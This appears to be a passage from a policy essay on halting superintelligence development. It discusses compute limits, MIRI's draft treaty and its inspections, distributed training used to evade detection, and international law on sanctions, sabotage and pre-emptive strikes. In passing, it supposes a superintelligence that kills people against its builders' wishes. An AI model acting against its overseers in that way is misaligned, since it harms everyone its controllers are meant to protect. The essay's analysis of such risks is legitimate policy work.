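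Progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself. That equals almost two years of ordinary progress, or nearly five years at the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year. The paper raises the concern that the next such discovery might come with little warning, and that some alternatives to deep learning, the training of large networks on which modern AI relies, might need far less compute.

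### Training on scattered chips

A developer might avoid building a detectable site by linking many small ones. This is difficult because chips training one model have to exchange huge amounts of data, and ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each group of chips work alone and share its results only occasionally. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with ten billion parameters on chips in several countries. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Other groups have since attempted larger runs.

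Training scattered across many sites is still slower, and each extra site adds a building, an electricity bill and staff. For a state, one well-hidden site is probably easier to run than a hundred small ones. For a loose group of private owners, scattering may be the only option, but they would have to recruit in public or trust many people.

Better methods for distributed training could also undermine a promising form of control, in which inspectors limit the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can run existing models but not train a large new one together. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Scher (2025) leaves open whether such limits would still work after such improvements.

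### MIRI's plan for a lasting halt

MIRI's draft is the most detailed account of what it would take to stop both large and hidden projects. It assumes that the United States and China lead the effort together, so it describes far more than one state could do. But a state seeking a lasting worldwide halt alone would have to achieve the same results.

Under the draft agreement, anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the approval of on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods from an approved list. Anything larger would be illegal. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Because people already have copies of powerful open models, the agreement would separately limit further training of existing models to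 10²³ operations.

Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's calculation, they could perform 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming they ran at about two and a half times the speed assumed earlier for the Sanders–Casar bill. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare such clusters, and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

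The agreement would also limit research on better training methods, distributed training, AI chips and alternatives to today's machine learning. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where the most important ones worked and place auditors in some organizations. Informants could claim asylum abroad. If the United States and China agreed that a site looked suspicious, its host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

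The authors doubt several parts of their own plan. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of its weak points, since a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing. The 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce, and nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. The plan also lets existing chips keep running, so a country that broke the agreement openly might reach ASI before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories would give more warning, but the authors judged the loss of useful AI too great.

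The draft also dates from a time when it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much AI research. It focuses on training, and inspectors can more easily tell whether someone is training a new model than what an existing one is working on. Coding agents now do much of the engineering at AI companies, so this focus already looks too narrow. The draft anticipated this problem and warned that checks would become more difficult and intrusive the longer governments waited.

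### What one state could check alone

A single state could carry out part of this programme through intelligence work and part through domestic law. The table separates these measures from those that need another government's consent.

| Task | What one state could do alone | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Use satellites, intercept messages | Entry to suspicious buildings |
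| Find small clusters | Register and search for them at home; pay informants abroad | Searches by foreign police |
| Trace existing chips | Demand records from its own companies | Records of foreign makers and resellers |
| Track new chips | Refuse export licences | Inspectors in foreign factories |
| Check what chips are doing | Inspect data centres at home | Constant access to foreign ones |
| Limit research | Ban it at home; forbid citizens to help foreign projects | Interviews with foreign researchers and similar bans |

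The United States could do the most alone, because it has excellent satellites and legal power over the companies that design most AI chips. For example, it could ask Nvidia to add location tracking to its software updates. But owners could refuse the update, and a capable government could probably defeat the tracking. China would know much less about chip sales, although it could search its own territory thoroughly. Most other G20 countries would depend on larger powers for intelligence, and MIRI expects the expense of monitoring to discourage smaller countries from even joining a coalition.

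Acting alone therefore works best against large foreign sites, which satellites can find. Small clusters and research are much harder to find, because most of the useful methods rely on police powers that end at the border. Informants are a partial exception. MIRI's paper rates whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size, and a single state can offer them money and asylum. But it can't make them come forward, and a small team of believers might include no one willing to inform.

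### Ever wider surveillance

The strongest objection to a lasting halt is that enforcement would have to reach smaller and smaller computers. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the 16-chip limit has to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. It would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years and then start to cover ordinary computers. Opponents of a pause predict that governments would eventually confiscate powerful home computers, block encrypted traffic to prevent people from training models together in secret, and inspect one another's military sites. They expect governments to give up long before that, because the controls would cost too much and somebody would always have a reason to cheat.

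*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts much of this argument. Its authors doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They want to restrict research so that such monitoring never becomes necessary. If a research ban slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the limit would take nearly seven years to fall to one chip.

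The ban would shift much of the surveillance from machines to people. The authors estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the relevant research, far fewer than own computers. Even so, officials would be watching scientists because of what they might discover. The authors concede that governments could abuse these powers but consider ASI a greater threat to freedom, since perhaps one to ten people would control it if its builders kept it obedient. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, openness and control by several countries.

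A state acting alone could adopt the first two safeguards at home, but it could not offer shared control. Foreigners under its surveillance would have no vote and probably no court to complain to. They would also have to trust that the state was not using the same spies and satellites to help its own companies.

The objection is much weaker against a short halt. After two years of threefold annual progress, the 16-chip limit would have fallen to about two H100s, which would still cost roughly $60,000 and which few private individuals would own. A government could therefore leave home computers alone during a two-year halt for negotiations or safety research. A halt of several decades would depend on a research ban that nobody yet knows how to verify.

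## Legal and ethical analysis: would a halt by one state be legitimate?

Most of a state's legal authority ends at its border, including the police powers it would need to find small AI projects. International law governs what it may do abroad, but few international courts can compel a state to appear. A halt could also be unlawful but justified, and a government that stopped AI by force would hope to be judged that way. In 2000 an independent commission reached that verdict on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, calling it "illegal but legitimate" because it lacked Security Council approval but had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

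### Bans and export controls

Any G20 country may ban advanced AI development on its own territory. International law doesn't oblige a state to host an industry, and such a ban wouldn't regulate what anyone does abroad. France, Germany and Italy would have to make it comply with European Union law, which harmonizes many rules for AI products but leaves national security to member states. Foreign owners of a closed laboratory might claim compensation if an investment treaty covered them, and American developers would probably argue in court that computer code is protected speech. These disputes could delay a ban or make it more expensive, but they wouldn't give another state the right to keep the laboratories open.

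Withholding chips is harder to defend. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not prohibit exports to one another, but one exception lets a member protect its essential security interests, for instance in an "emergency in international relations". China complained to the WTO about US chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has defended them on national security grounds. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could check whether such an emergency existed, but Washington maintains that each state decides this for itself. A country that withheld chips from everyone because it feared ASI would have to argue that peacetime research in other countries was an emergency.

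Another exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. It doesn't allow arbitrary discrimination, so a country that cut off foreign developers while letting its own continue training would probably lose a legal challenge. A ban at home would strengthen the legal case for an export ban.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a further defence, the precautionary principle, under which states should act against a severe danger to human health even if nobody can yet establish how likely it is. The article argues that the principle is already part of international law and would justify restrictions on AI if another state challenged them. In 1998, WTO judges declined to decide whether the principle had that status, so a government could not count on this defence. The article also derives from the principle a duty to cooperate with other states, which would be a problem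 for a government that had not consulted any.

A country that broke WTO rules would probably face few consequences. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a member that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

### Sanctions and sabotage

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ruled that an American trade embargo against Nicaragua broke a treaty between the two countries but did not break the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Economic pressure on another state to halt AI development would therefore usually be lawful unless a treaty ruled it out.

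Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, apply international law to the sabotage of a rival's AI research in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent armed attack on the United States, so Washington could not claim self-defence. But they think some cyber operations could slow Chinese AI without doing enough harm to count as force. Such operations would still have to respect the rule against intervention, which forbids coercing a state over matters it is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen would judge coercion by the intended result, so an operation meant to dictate China's policy might be coercive, while a carefully designed one that only impeded its research might not be.

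This distinction is a problem for MAIM. Sabotage is a better deterrent if the target knows what it must stop doing, but the more clearly an attacker links sabotage to a demand, the more it looks like coercion. Corn and Jensen also wrote about AI research in general, not ASI. Some governments take a stricter view of cyber operations. France holds that a cyberattack on its computer systems can itself violate its sovereignty, but Britain doesn't recognize such a rule.

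A state could lawfully build the system for a pivotal project at home. Using that system to disable other countries' AI projects would raise the same legal questions as any other sabotage, on a far larger scale.

### Threats and strikes

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force, as Carayannis and Draper note in an article on artificial superintelligence (ASI) and war. A state may use force on another state's territory if the other state consents, if the Security Council authorizes it, or in self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51.

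The ICJ advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. Xi's hypothetical nuclear ultimatum would therefore be illegal even if he never launched a missile. Any resulting agreement would also be vulnerable, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties obtained by an unlawful threat of force. If an American president signed a halt under such a threat, later presidents would have a good legal reason to ignore it.

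Existing law gives little support to the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that sabotaging a bid for ASI dominance would be self-defence. In the Nicaragua case the ICJ held that no rule limits a state's weapons unless the state has accepted one, and an unfinished AI model is further from an attack than a stockpile of missiles. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) treats the law's neglect of peacetime military technology as a serious gap and proposes a framework, *jus ante bellum* (law before war), to address the risks while the technology is still in development. This framework would be useful to a government worried about ASI, but states have not adopted anything like it.

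### The *Caroline* test

To judge whether a state may strike before an attack happens, lawyers still use the words of Daniel Webster, an American secretary of state, about a British raid in 1837. That December, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and set fire to the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Webster later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

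An ASI project fits this test badly. Its builders may not intend to attack anyone, and in the disaster that advocates of a halt fear most, the system would kill people against its builders' wishes. The danger may be years away or may never arrive. And a government that has commissioned a secret study and compared its options has had plenty of time to deliberate. Some lawyers would reject the claim without applying the test. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* describes a school that reads Article 51 literally and allows no force in self-defence until an armed attack has taken place.

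Other lawyers would relax the test, because modern weapons can strike with almost no warning. On one view, a threat is imminent once the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it, even if the harm would come much later. George W. Bush's government went further in 2002, claiming a right to act against grave threats even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would let AI systems authorize force against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call highly provocative. They were writing about machines that make self-defence decisions, not attacks on AI projects, but a government's lawyers could use the same principle to justify such an attack.

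The last-chance argument applies better to ASI than to most threats, since there may be no defence against a hostile superintelligence once it exists. But a state has to know when its last chance is, and a government that expected a breakthrough every year could use the argument every year. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that states have already stretched a narrow exception into a broad doctrine of preventive force, with Israel and Iran as their main example. Kushwaha and Jaiswal (2026), in *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51*, also see a crisis in the law of anticipatory self-defence.

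The target could also invoke a looser rule. If the rule allowed China to bomb an American laboratory because it might one day build ASI, it would also allow the United States to bomb Chinese missile bases because they might one day be used to attack the laboratory.

### Necessity and the Security Council

A state that can't claim self-defence might plead necessity, which can excuse breaking an international obligation in an extreme situation. The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube, but abandoned the work, saying that the project endangered the environment. To succeed, Hungary had to show that it was protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, that breaking the agreement was the only way to protect it, and that Hungary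 had not helped to cause the situation.

Hungary lost, partly because the dangers were uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. But the judges accepted that a distant danger might count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky could claim that ASI meets this standard, but a government that put the risk at 10% could not. The United States would also have trouble showing that it had not contributed to the danger, since its companies lead the field. In any case, necessity can't excuse an act of aggression such as bombing a data centre, though it might excuse breaching a trade agreement.

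The Security Council has much wider powers, because it can act against any threat to international peace without waiting for an armed attack. *Internet Attacks*, a paper on rules for cyber conflict, gives the example of a blockade, which would be unlawful if one state imposed it alone but lawful if the Council authorized it. The Council can also make rules for all states, as it did in 2004 when it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups.

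A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council could therefore authorize action against a dangerous project in Brazil or Saudi Arabia, but the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers, could each block a resolution against their own companies. The General Assembly has no veto and could recommend a halt by a large majority. Its support would help politically but would probably not make an attack lawful.

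### Protective actions in MIRI's draft treaty

Article XII of MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let any member take "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that another state or group was developing ASI or was about to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, and members could take them against a state whether or not it had joined the treaty. The article's premise is that ASI anywhere would threaten everyone. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require a state to act first.

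The draft also limits how members may use force. They should use it only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, unless there is no time. They have to minimize civilian harm where practical and publish their reasons and the conditions for stopping. They may not take territory or try to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and an executive council reviews each action.

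Protective actions against a member would have a plausible legal basis, because the member would have agreed to them when it joined, though lawyers might dispute whether a state can consent so far in advance. The legal basis for acting against a state that never joined is weak, because a treaty can't remove the rights of countries that haven't signed it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

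*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, would treat unauthorized AI development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer intended. A state that withdrew from the treaty would remain open to protective actions. The draft acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law. It does, however, require the council to report its reviews to a conference in which every member has a vote, a requirement missing from the later draft's article on protective actions.

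MIRI's list of precedents includes the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states are willing to carry out such attacks, but several governments considered them illegal.

A single state could adopt the draft's limits. Before a strike, it could announce what it would attack and what would make it stop, and promise to seek no territory, which might make retaliation a little less likely. The premise that ASI anywhere threatens everyone would be as true for one state as for fifty. But a state acting alone would have no consent from the target, no promise from others to hold back and no outside body to review its evidence, so it would be judging its own case.

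### Risks that people never agreed to

The first ethical argument for acting alone is that a company trying to build ASI would be risking the lives of about 8.2 billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it, even if catastrophe is far less likely than MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of 82 million lives, about as many as died in the Second World War. Most people would think it right for a tenant in a block of flats to stop a neighbour from testing explosives there, even without asking all the other tenants first.

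In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that, under international law, a state may not allow activities on its territory that cause serious injury in another state. A government could use this rule to demand that a foreign AI project stop, and perhaps to justify proportionate economic measures if it didn't, but not to justify force.

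Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also emphasises consent. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he supports prohibiting superintelligence until the public consents to it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. He wants Britain to ban its development at home first and then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. This approach respects people who haven't agreed to the risk of superintelligence, and it doesn't expose them to a new risk.

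A military attack would not respect them in the same way. It might start a nuclear war, and the people who would die in that war haven't consented either. A false alarm could also prompt an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't easily be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They also warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

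A successful halt could also harm people by delaying safe ASI, which might cure diseases and end a great deal of poverty. About 62 million people die each year. If safe ASI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year halt would lead to 310 million deaths that could have been prevented. If we count only people alive now, the halt would have to cut the chance of extinction by nearly four percentage points to save as many lives on average as it lost (310 million ÷ 8.2 billion). A two-year halt would have to cut it by less than one point. A halt that only postponed the same danger would not meet this threshold, however long it lasted. Counting future generations would make the case for caution much stronger, since extinction would prevent all of them from living.

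A halt enforced by one state also raises a question about that state's power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would hardly change their power over ordinary people. This is a fair answer for the kind of ban the book advocates, which would also bind the governments enforcing it. It works less well for one state that polices the world, because that state would decide which foreign projects were too dangerous and no one could stop it from exempting itself. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit calls living under another's unchecked power to interfere "domination", even if the powerful party never abuses it. Foreigners would have reason to object to that power even if they agreed that ASI had to be stopped.

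### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-intentioned governments can misjudge when to act, and such a mistake becomes more likely as more of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. The most optimistic country's judgement then determines the outcome for everyone.

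Suppose that stopping ASI by force would be a mistake, and that each of N states has a chance p of wrongly judging that it must do so. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one state acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 19 states independently has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 62% (1 − 0.95¹⁹). The table compares three groups: the United States and China, the six nuclear-armed G20 countries, and all 19 countries.

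| Each state's chance of error | 2 states | 6 states | 19 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 62% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | 86% |

The last column is too pessimistic in some ways. Most of the nineteen couldn't stop an American project, though even a failed attack could start a war. Governments also read the same research and share intelligence, so their errors wouldn't be independent. If they always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 5% no matter how many governments there were.

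The same curse applies to building ASI. If ten developers could each build it, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That is the chance if everyone is acting for the common good, and money and rivalry would raise it. Launching an unsafe ASI might also be irreversible, whereas a government can withdraw a mistaken export ban within weeks. The curse is therefore an argument against any party taking a drastic and irreversible step on its judgement alone, whether an attack or the launch of an ASI.

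The unilateralist's curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. One state that wrongly believed ASI to be safe could spoil a worldwide halt by refusing to join. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council veto as an example of this problem.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which anyone able to act alone should become less willing to do so. A government could share its evidence with the others and see whether they still disagree. If it can't, it should consider how reliable its own estimate is, given that it is the most alarmed of the group. In one version of their model, if only one state is able to act, it should do so if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. If four states are able to act, each should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero, roughly the size of a typical error.

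A government could also accept a majority vote. If nineteen states voted and each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong majority would be less than one in a hundred million. That chance would be much higher if the states shared the same errors, but a vote would still protect against one unusually alarmed government. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the voters should be the states able to act or everyone the decision would affect, which for ASI means the whole world. They also see a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but means to go ahead whatever the result. This would apply to a state determined to build ASI or to bomb the facilities developing it.

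Conformity would sometimes have prevented good decisions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them would presumably have objected. A government convinced that ASI would kill everyone might see itself in Ellsberg's position. It should at least find out why other governments haven't acted. If they have studied the same evidence and found it weak, the government has reason to doubt its own judgement. If they are just as worried but lack the means to act, or hope that someone else will take the risk, their inaction is little evidence that the government is wrong.

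### Why acceptance matters for success

Foreign suppliers, allied intelligence services and engineers who know of hidden projects are more likely to help with a halt they consider fair.

America's two wars against Iraq show how much a state can gain when others accept its actions as legitimate. The Security Council authorized the use of force before the 1991 war, and other countries paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded without clear authorization. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and American taxpayers paid for most of the war. Iraq's neighbours also had their own reasons to pay in 1991, apart from the Council's vote, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the year before had frightened them.

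Acceptance also depends on who makes the decision. Bostrom and colleagues expect people to accept majority votes and existing institutions much more readily than an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide. Many governments would consider it little fairer than that to let the most heavily armed state decide about AI.

A halt doesn't need every country's approval. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect projects in countries that stayed outside. Its draft treaty also encourages countries to join by letting members keep and buy AI chips under monitoring while cutting off outsiders. The United States could offer a similar bargain by itself. It could keep selling chips to countries that accepted inspections and open its own data centres to the same inspections. It could also publish its evidence, put its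 case to the Security Council even if it expected a veto, and set the halt to end on a fixed date unless other countries agreed to renew it. A government planning a surprise attack could do almost none of this beforehand, and would have to seek acceptance afterwards from countries it had just endangered.
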